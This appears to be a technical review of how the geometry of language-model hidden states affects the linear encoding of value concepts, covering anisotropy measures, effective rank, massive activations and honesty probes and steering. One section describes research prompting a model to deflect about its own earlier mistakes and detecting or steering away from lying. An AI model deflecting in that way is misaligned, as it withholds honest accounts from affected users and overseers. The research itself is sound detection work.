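# Does the global geometry of language model representations constrain how values are encoded?

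## Hidden states, directions and what the question asks

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is honest, correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. Together, the hidden states also form a lopsided shape. They share a large common offset, a few coordinates take extreme values, and most of the variation runs along a small number of directions. This shape might limit how a model can encode a property like honesty, or it might leave the encoding intact and only distort the results of the methods researchers use to find it.

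### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. An embedding matrix, in effect a lookup table, gives each token a starting vector of d numbers. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, put d between 1,024 and 16,384 in practice, and the vocabulary at 50,000 to 300,000 tokens. Each layer has two parts: attention, which gathers information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the update at layer ℓ as a plain sum:

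h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and many papers use "residual-stream activations" to mean hidden states.

The model normalises the hidden state before either part reads it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Under both, doubling a hidden state's length doesn't change the layer's input, so adding a vector of fixed length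 makes less difference to a long hidden state than to a short one. The layer then reads the normalised vector by multiplying it by matrices of learned weights, which amounts to taking dot products with fixed directions.

After the last layer, L, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u(y) for each token y in the vocabulary:

score(y) = u(y) · norm(h(L))

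A function called softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

Apart from normalisation, the model reads from and writes to the hidden state through linear maps. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives this as a reason to expect concepts to lie along straight directions, since linear maps can manipulate such concepts with little distortion. Elhage and colleagues also infer from this linearity that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate has a special role. Their account is an idealisation, because it leaves out normalisation and trained models do contain coordinates with extreme values.

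### Mean, covariance and cosine

Suppose a researcher runs a model on many texts and records n hidden states, h₁ to hₙ, at one layer. Their mean is the average vector, and a mean far from zero is the common offset:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

The covariance matrix describes how the hidden states spread around that mean:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

C is a d-by-d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. For any direction u of length one, uᵀCu is the variance of the hidden states along u. The principal directions are the mutually perpendicular directions that C stretches without turning:

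C u = λ u

Here λ is the variance along u. The hidden states vary most along the first principal direction. The second has the greatest variance of all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variances, sorted from largest to smallest, form the covariance spectrum. Elhage and colleagues ran this analysis on token embeddings and unembedding vectors, and found that the spectrum fell off quickly in models with many dimensions, so most of the variance in these vectors lay along a small fraction of the available directions.

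Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A shared offset can greatly distort it. For example, the two-coordinate hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

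Anisotropy, the uneven use of directions, can refer to either an offset or a skewed spectrum, and one can occur without the other. An offset raises the average cosine between hidden states. A skewed spectrum lowers the effective rank, which is a count of the directions that carry appreciable variance. Subtracting the mean from every hidden state removes the offset but does not change C.

### The linear representation hypothesis

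The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The modern form of the claim, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. By the end of 2022, only five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", some of them in other fields. Lee and colleagues counted 612 by December 2025.

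The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, fails because some language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which a single direction can't represent. The weak version covers only some features and is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one feature, one model, one layer and one set of inputs. A small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers for black and white pieces in its hidden states reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

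*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formally describes a hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Models appear to track more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concept vectors must overlap, which is known as superposition. A more developed theory, by Park and colleagues, links reading and steering through a "causal inner product", which replaces the ordinary dot product. The theory applies only to the final layer and to concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, such as male and female. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pair. The case for linear value concepts therefore rests on experiments, which mostly find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. For example, a study of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness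 and other behaviours got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

### Finding and using an honesty direction

For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 scenarios in which a system prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and an affected user then asks about it. Each scenario has two versions, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model answers both, and the researchers average its hidden states over each answer at a chosen layer, which gives 50 vectors for honest answers and 50 for dishonest ones.

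The simplest direction to take from such data is the mean difference, the average of one group minus the average of the other:

Δ = μ(honest) − μ(dishonest)

A probe is a linear classifier trained on labeled hidden states. It gives each hidden state h a score w·h, usually plus a constant b, and classifies the state as honest if the score is high enough. Logistic regression, the method Herbster and colleagues used, chooses w and b so that the scores, converted to probabilities, fit the labels as well as possible. Their probe direction lay close to the mean difference at every layer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares the mean difference and logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, which also takes the covariance into account.

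Probes of this kind work well, though far from perfectly. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's hidden state when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie in the last message?" The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rates on lies and on honest answers, had a median of 0.82 across models. The median fell to 0.79 when the question asked about honesty or truthfulness instead of lying.

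Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Herbster and colleagues gave v a length equal to the gap between the two group averages along the probe direction, so α = 1 moves a hidden state by one gap. They then steered Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, with a system prompt instructing it to deflect. A second model scored the steered answers at about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty across three steering methods. All three methods improved honesty, with the best results near layer 26. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) instead makes the step at each token proportional to the length of the hidden state there.

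A mean difference and a probe's weights are both lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different kinds of object. A mean difference is a displacement, while a probe is a rule that assigns a score to each point. Suppose every value of the first coordinate were multiplied by ten. A mean difference of (1, 1) would become (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) would need weights (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. Two vectors that coincide under one scaling can therefore point in quite different directions under another, so the closeness that Herbster and colleagues observed depends on their data and their coordinates.

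### What "values" means

A value concept is one that people use to judge conduct, such as harm, refusal, honesty or a character trait. Researchers find directions for all of these in the same way, by comparing hidden states on contrasting prompts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe subtracting the average hidden state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They also steer models with directions for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism.

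None of this requires a model to hold values as a person does. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses "lying" for a linear signal that separates true from false assertions, and explicitly makes no claim about knowledge or intent. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential study, calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it believes, which presupposes something that counts as a belief. One reason for caution is that the study's indicator for immorality activated on the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and the study concedes that the indicator may not reliably track intent, if there is any.

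A direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also contain whatever else varies with the concept in those examples, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. In the scenarios of Herbster and colleagues, for example, the honest and dishonest answers differ in the instructions they follow as well as in honesty.

### Three questions in one

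Whether the shape of the space constrains the encoding of values breaks down into three questions, and they can have different answers.

Lee and colleagues give a criterion for testing whether an uneven space prevents a value concept from having a linear encoding at all. A layer encodes a concept linearly, for a given model and set of inputs, if some linear readout recovers the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance. One probe that meets the tolerance is therefore enough to show that a linear encoding exists, whatever the average cosine. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a probe that reads only the second coordinate can distinguish them without error.

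If the encoding exists, the shape of the space can affect which direction a method finds. Yao and colleagues note that a mean difference can be computed without defining length or angle. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, requires such a definition, as does a probe whose training penalises large weights. Different methods can therefore find different directions in the same hidden states. Sample size also matters, because the chance error in an average is largest along the directions in which hidden states vary most.

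Does the shape also change what happens when someone uses the direction? A probe can show that information is present without showing that later layers use it, so Lee and colleagues separate how a representation forms from how it is used. *Representation Engineering* compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good a described situation is for the people in it. Logistic regression found the direction that classified situations best, but adding or subtracting that direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The mean difference did best when the study also tested steering and removal.

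## How anisotropy and effective rank are measured

Researchers usually measure a common offset with average cosine similarity. They measure a skewed spectrum with effective rank, which has several versions that can give very different values for the same hidden states.

### Average cosine similarity

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh defined the anisotropy of a layer as the expected cosine similarity between two randomly chosen tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimate it from n random pairs of tokens x and y:

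average cosine = (1/n) Σ cos(h(x), h(y))

Timkey and van Schijndel measured an anisotropy of 0.98 in one layer of XLNet, a model from 2019. They measured 0.10 and 0.13 for two older sets of word vectors, which give each word a single fixed vector.

Scaling every hidden state to length one makes it clear what this number depends on. In a large sample, the average cosine is then the squared length of the mean vector, and the variances along all directions make up the rest:

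average cosine = ‖μ‖² = 1 − Σᵢ λᵢ

The average cosine therefore determines the total variance of the scaled vectors, but not how that variance is divided among directions. Wang (2026) uses the same identity in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*. After fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on ordinary instruction data, Wang found an average cosine of 0.39 at the last layer, so about 39% of the squared length of the scaled hidden states came from an offset common to all of them.

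### Counting the directions in use

Measures of the spectrum start from each principal direction's share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ. The entropy-based effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, exponentiates the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The participation ratio squares the shares instead:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports both measures and the stable rank. For centred data, the stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance, or 1/p₁.

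All three equal d when d directions share the variance evenly, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. Between these extremes they differ in how much the small variances count. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, work with a family of entropies that connects them:

S(q) = log(Σᵢ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

Exponentiating S(q) gives the effective rank as q approaches 1, the participation ratio at q = 2, and the stable rank as q goes to infinity. A higher q puts more weight on the largest variance, so the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds the effective rank. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the participation ratio and the effective rank because the effective rank responds to the long tail of small variances, while the participation ratio responds mostly to the dominant directions.

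IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1. It scales the list of variances to a standard length, takes its distance from a list of ones, and converts that distance into a score. The algebra reduces to a rescaled participation ratio:

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

An offset therefore does not affect IsoScore. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites Rudman and colleagues for the point that some conclusions about anisotropy depend on brittle metrics.

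Papers use the name RankMe for two different statistics. The original definition takes the hidden states without subtracting their mean and computes the entropy of their singular values, while the other formula uses variances. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so a single dominant direction lowers the entropy much less when it is computed from singular values than from variances. Wang warns that some code silently substitutes one statistic for the other.

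### Two cases that separate offset from spectrum

Two invented sets of hidden states, each with 1,000 coordinates, show how far these measures can diverge. In Case A, every coordinate has a variance of 1, and the mean is 100 for one coordinate and zero for the rest. In Case B, every coordinate has a mean of zero, and the variance is 10,000 for one coordinate and 1 for the rest.

| Measure | Case A: large offset | Case B: skewed spectrum |
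|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.91 | 0 |
| Stable rank | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Entropy-based rank from singular values, mean subtracted | 1,000 | 723 |
| Participation ratio, mean not subtracted | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In Case A, the offset contributes 100² = 10,000 to a typical squared length of 11,000, which gives the average cosine of 0.91 even though the variance is the same in every direction. In Case B, most hidden states lie close to one axis, with half pointing each way along it, so large positive and negative cosines cancel out. An average cosine of zero is therefore not evidence that a model's variance is spread evenly across directions.

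Without centring (last row), the average squared value is about 10,000 in one coordinate and 1 in the others in both cases, so the measure can't distinguish an offset from a skewed spectrum. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies these measures to text embeddings, subtracts the mean first because the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum.

The difference also matters when comparing hidden states by cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a coordinate with a large but constant value adds roughly the same amount to every cosine, so the other coordinates still determine how pairs rank by similarity. A coordinate with a large variance largely determines that ranking.

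### The first token and the layer profile

In many models the first token of a prompt has a hidden state far longer than any other, because a few of its coordinates take extreme values. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly this one vector affects the spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and c = M/R. Before centring, the share of the total squared length along the top direction is then at least:

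p₁ ≥ (c + a) / (c + 1)

Here a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other hidden states align with the first. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. Then c is about 1,000, and one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total, even if the other 999 hidden states are spread evenly across directions.

Centring doesn't solve this problem, because one very large vector among many ordinary ones also produces a very large variance. Wang measured the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, whose hidden states have 1,024 coordinates, before and after scaling each token's vector to the same length. RankMe here refers to the original version.

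| Layer of Qwen3-0.6B | Scaling | Variance in top direction | Effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | none | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 of 28 | equal length | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last | none | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| Last | equal length | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

The same layer thus has an effective rank of 1 without scaling and 309 with it. The larger figure better describes the next layer's input, because the model also normalises each hidden state before a layer processes it. Scaling makes little difference at the last layer, since Wang recorded those vectors after the model's final normalisation.

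The first token also accounts for much of the typical profile across layers. Skean and colleagues found that the entropy of the spectrum within a prompt dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open research models, and that the dip deepens as the models grow from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Entropy stays high throughout BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, has a flatter curve. An image model that predicts the next patch also showed the dip, so they attribute it to training models to predict the next item.

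Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same valley in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and others, and in single-prompt tests of models with up to 120 billion parameters. The valley typically spans from about 20% to 85% of the network's depth. It begins where the first token's vector becomes extremely long and ends as the other vectors approach it in length. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance develops differently, because the vectors start long and then all except the first shrink.

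To test what causes the valley, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in several steps, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers blocked all of them. Next-token training may still be why models develop the long vector. But the experiment shows that the valley mostly reflects one token, and it is weak evidence of how the other tokens' representations are spread through the space.

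Linear classifiers also still work in the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained one at every layer on multiple-choice questions and a sentence classification task, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, where the measured entropy is lowest. Skean and colleagues compared layers on 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text, and some middle layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2 to 16% on average.

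### Sample size and the choice of tokens

A sample of n hidden states has at most n − 1 directions with any variance once the mean is gone, so a small sample puts a ceiling on every rank. The bias remains well above that limit. For normally distributed data with d equal variances, the participation ratio of a sample is roughly:

PR(sample) ≈ d / (1 + d/n)

A sample of 200 from Case A would give about 167 instead of 1,000, and even 10,000 hidden states would give only about 909.

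*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) ran into the same problem with a different quantity, the covariance of gradients. Using 200 prompts per model, it estimated that 95% of the variance lay in about 96 directions for Mistral-7B and 100 for Qwen3-14B. However, the leading 128 directions from one half of the prompts didn't match those from the other half, so the study treats these figures as descriptions of the sample, not as the models' true ranks. Wang used about 31,000 token vectors, far more than the 1,024 coordinates, but they came from only 256 texts. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

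These measurements depend on which tokens are sampled as well as how many. Skean and colleagues calculate one entropy from the tokens within a prompt and another from the average vector of each prompt in a large set. In Pythia 410M, repeating tokens lowered the within-prompt entropy of the middle layers, random tokens raised it in the first few layers, and longer prompts raised it overall. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* recommends separate measurements for prompt tokens, early and late answer tokens, written-out reasoning and refusals. If all these tokens are pooled, the rank could change simply because a model starts to refuse more often.

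### Intrinsic dimension

Every rank measure so far counts linear directions, so it can overstate how many independent ways hidden states vary if they lie along a curve. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although the angle alone is enough to locate each point.

Intrinsic dimension captures this by looking only at near neighbours. In a space of D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power D, so when D is high the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. If mᵢ is the ratio of these two distances for point i, the simplest estimate from n points is:

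D = n / Σᵢ log mᵢ

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, applied a generalised version to 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, whose representations all have 4,096 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. Measured across the tokens of a single prompt, it was on the order of 10, while studies that take only the last token from each of many prompts typically find about 40.

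The choice of tokens can reverse a result. Shuffling the words of a prompt raised the dimension of the tokens within it, whereas an earlier study found that shuffling lowered the dimension of last tokens taken from different prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the tokens of one coherent text share a meaning, which keeps their dimension low, while last tokens from unrelated prompts mostly reflect how varied the prompts are.

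They also trained a linear classifier to separate malicious from benign prompts using only the intrinsic dimension at each layer of Llama 3 8B. Its accuracy was 90 to 94% on three datasets. In one dataset, the benign examples came from a general text collection, so the classifier may have detected differences in the kind of text rather than harm. Estimates of intrinsic dimension also become unreliable for short prompts, and accuracy ranged from 60 to 89% on prompts of 100 to 200 tokens.

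### Feed-forward layers

The gap between the participation ratio and the effective rank can also be informative. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied the vectors inside feed-forward networks, which are usually wider than the hidden state. They trained Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch and varied the width of these vectors from one to eight times that of the hidden state.

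In the 130-million-parameter model, making the feed-forward network eight times as wide raised the effective rank from 135 to 1,257 but the participation ratio only from 14 to 53. Across the three models, the effective rank grew roughly in proportion to the width, with exponents of 0.87 to 1.07. The participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.60, though the fit was poor in two of the three models. Extra width therefore mostly added directions with little variance.

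In the same study, Jha and Reagen normalised after each block in the 250-million-parameter model. The narrowest version trained well, but the version 2.67 times as wide failed. Nearly all its variance fell into one or two directions, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27 to 1,428. Normalising the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 25. A low effective rank alone doesn't show that a model is broken, however, because the middle of Qwen3-0.6B has an unscaled effective rank of 1.06 and the model works normally.

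### How effective rank changes during training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank during the training of Pythia and OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For each saved version of a model, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each of 15,000 pieces of web text. They call their measure RankMe, but their formula is the entropy-based effective rank of the covariance.

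Pretraining went through three phases, although the prediction error fell almost steadily. In the first, while the learning rate was still rising, the effective rank dropped quickly and the models produced repetitive text. In the second, the rank grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. This match peaked near the end of the phase. In the third, the variance concentrated along the leading directions and the rank fell again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later.

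Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear model. Compression appeared only if some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. Across the saved versions of six real models, accuracy on the science questions of SciQ correlated with effective rank at −0.62 to −0.89. Since accuracy and geometry both change during training, these correlations don't establish that compression makes a model better, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

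For later training they used Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that went through three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, steadily raised the effective rank. Li and colleagues link the rise to memorising the examples at the expense of robustness. In a related test on OLMo-2 1B, models with longer pretraining fitted a set of Anthropic dialogues better after fine-tuning, but their performance on a different instruction dataset levelled off or became slightly worse.
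- Preference training, by a method called direct preference optimization, teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. It also raised the rank, and Li and colleagues note that its objective resembles contrastive methods that have the same effect in vision models.
- Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, lowered the rank. After 2,400 steps the model beat its starting point on competition problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but did worse when it had 256. Li and colleagues link the lower rank to a narrower range of solutions.

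Many kinds of change could raise the effective rank during preference training, so these results don't show whether the model came to encode harm or honesty more clearly. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a better model, either. When Wang repeatedly trained Qwen3-0.6B on the same eight examples, its error on new text was 75% higher than after normal fine-tuning, and its effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329.

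Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's performance depends on the high-variance directions. When they kept only the top 10 principal directions of the hidden states in OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on SciQ fell from 97% to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping the top 50 raised accuracy to only 31%, but removing those 50 left it at 97%. The other five models showed the same pattern, so the information needed for these questions lay mostly in directions that have little influence on the participation ratio.

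## Rogue dimensions and massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates produce most of the common offset and much of the variation in cosine similarity. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance is so large that it dominates cosine similarity. A massive activation is an extreme value in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Researchers disagree about why transformers develop these extremes and whether models depend on them. These coordinates matter for the study of values because one of them might encode a concept such as harm, or they might only distort attempts to find that concept elsewhere.

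### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it is easy to see how much each one adds. For two hidden states u and v, Timkey and van Schijndel define the contribution of coordinate i as:

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaged over random pairs of tokens, these contributions add up to the average cosine. They would all be about the same size if the anisotropy were spread evenly across the coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated them for four early transformers with 768 coordinates each, using 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in cosine between pairs the remaining coordinates explained.

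| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without top coordinate | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 15.0% |

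In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08. In two older sets of word vectors, by contrast, no coordinate contributes more than 11% of the average cosine similarity.

GPT-2's top coordinate accounts for three quarters of the average cosine similarity, but most of the variation between pairs remains when that coordinate is removed. The coordinate's value must therefore be large but fairly steady across tokens. Removing five coordinates brought the average cosine similarity to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models. The published figures for variation after removing five coordinates are the same as those for removing three, so they don't show whether the fourth and fifth coordinates affect the variation.

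These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between the effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. A high cosine between two hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them alike, at least near the end of the network, where little computation remains.

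The coordinates with the highest variance responded mainly to full stops and the first position in the text. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, massive values appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while the median is 0.2. These values appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. "Outlier features", by contrast, are coordinates with large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten of them, and none is coordinate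 1415 or 2533.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by setting them to fixed values in the layer where they first appear. Setting four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts left accuracy almost unchanged. The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they carry very little information about the input, much like the constant term in a linear equation.

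Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values form in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In the early layers, this map turns its hidden state towards a particular direction, s.
2. One or two early feed-forward blocks greatly amplify anything along s. In each affected coordinate k, the output is roughly λₖ(s·h)², where h is the normalised hidden state and λₖ is very large. Because these coordinates share the same s, they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.
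3. The hidden state is a running sum, so the extreme values persist until late blocks add values of the opposite sign.
4. In between, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which makes every coordinate tiny except the extreme ones. Each layer therefore receives almost the same input from the first token in every prompt.
5. That constant input produces a nearly constant key, the vector that attention compares with later tokens to decide where to look. Many attention heads match it closely, and the first token draws a large share of attention whatever it means. Researchers call this an attention sink.

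In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early attention heads.

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position, so they act as a constant bias.

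### Rare and frequent tokens

Attention sinks account for extreme values at a few tokens, but not for an offset that nearly all tokens share. In 2019 Jun Gao and colleagues proposed that rare tokens cause such an offset among the token vectors. At each prediction, training moves the unembedding vector u(y) of every incorrect token y away from the current hidden state h:

Δu(y) = −η p(y) h

Here η is the learning rate and p(y) is the probability that the model gave to y. A common token is often the correct answer, and each time it is, training pulls its vector back towards h. A rare token is seldom the correct answer, so training almost always pushes its vector away. If the hidden states already share an offset, these pushes mostly point in the same direction, so the vectors of rare tokens drift together. Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so in those models the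 drift also affects the input embeddings.

Timkey and van Schijndel report that Gao and colleagues improved machine translation results with a training penalty on the cosine between token vectors. This supports the idea that the drift does some harm. But the argument is about token vectors, and it assumes an offset in the hidden states without explaining it.

Giovanni Puccetti and colleagues found in 2022 that outlier coordinates in the hidden states correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data. A 2021 study by Olga Kovaleva and colleagues linked outliers to unusually large scaling weights in LayerNorm. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites both findings. Neither correlation establishes a cause, but a coordinate for frequency could be useful because a model with no other evidence about the next token does best by predicting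 each token at its overall frequency.

### Why the extremes line up with coordinates

A direction with a large mean or variance could point anywhere, and a randomly oriented one would have its size spread over all the coordinates. The earlier work on transformer circuits noted that rotating the whole space should make no difference to a model. When extreme values nevertheless fall on single coordinates, the model has a privileged basis.

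In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If no coordinate is special, the kurtosis across a hidden state's coordinates should be 3. Higher values indicate a privileged basis.

They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme coordinates remained. They then rotated the trained model's space, which barely changed its error, so the model didn't depend on storing large and small numbers in separate coordinates. Finally, they trained models that applied fixed random rotations whenever a layer read or wrote the hidden state. These models predicted text as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their hidden states was almost exactly 3. The extremes reappeared in the coordinates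 that the layers used internally when all layers shared one rotation, but almost disappeared when every read and write had its own.

This left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight according to the recent size of that weight's own gradients, so it treats coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues don't claim to have proved this explanation, and they never trained a model without Adam.

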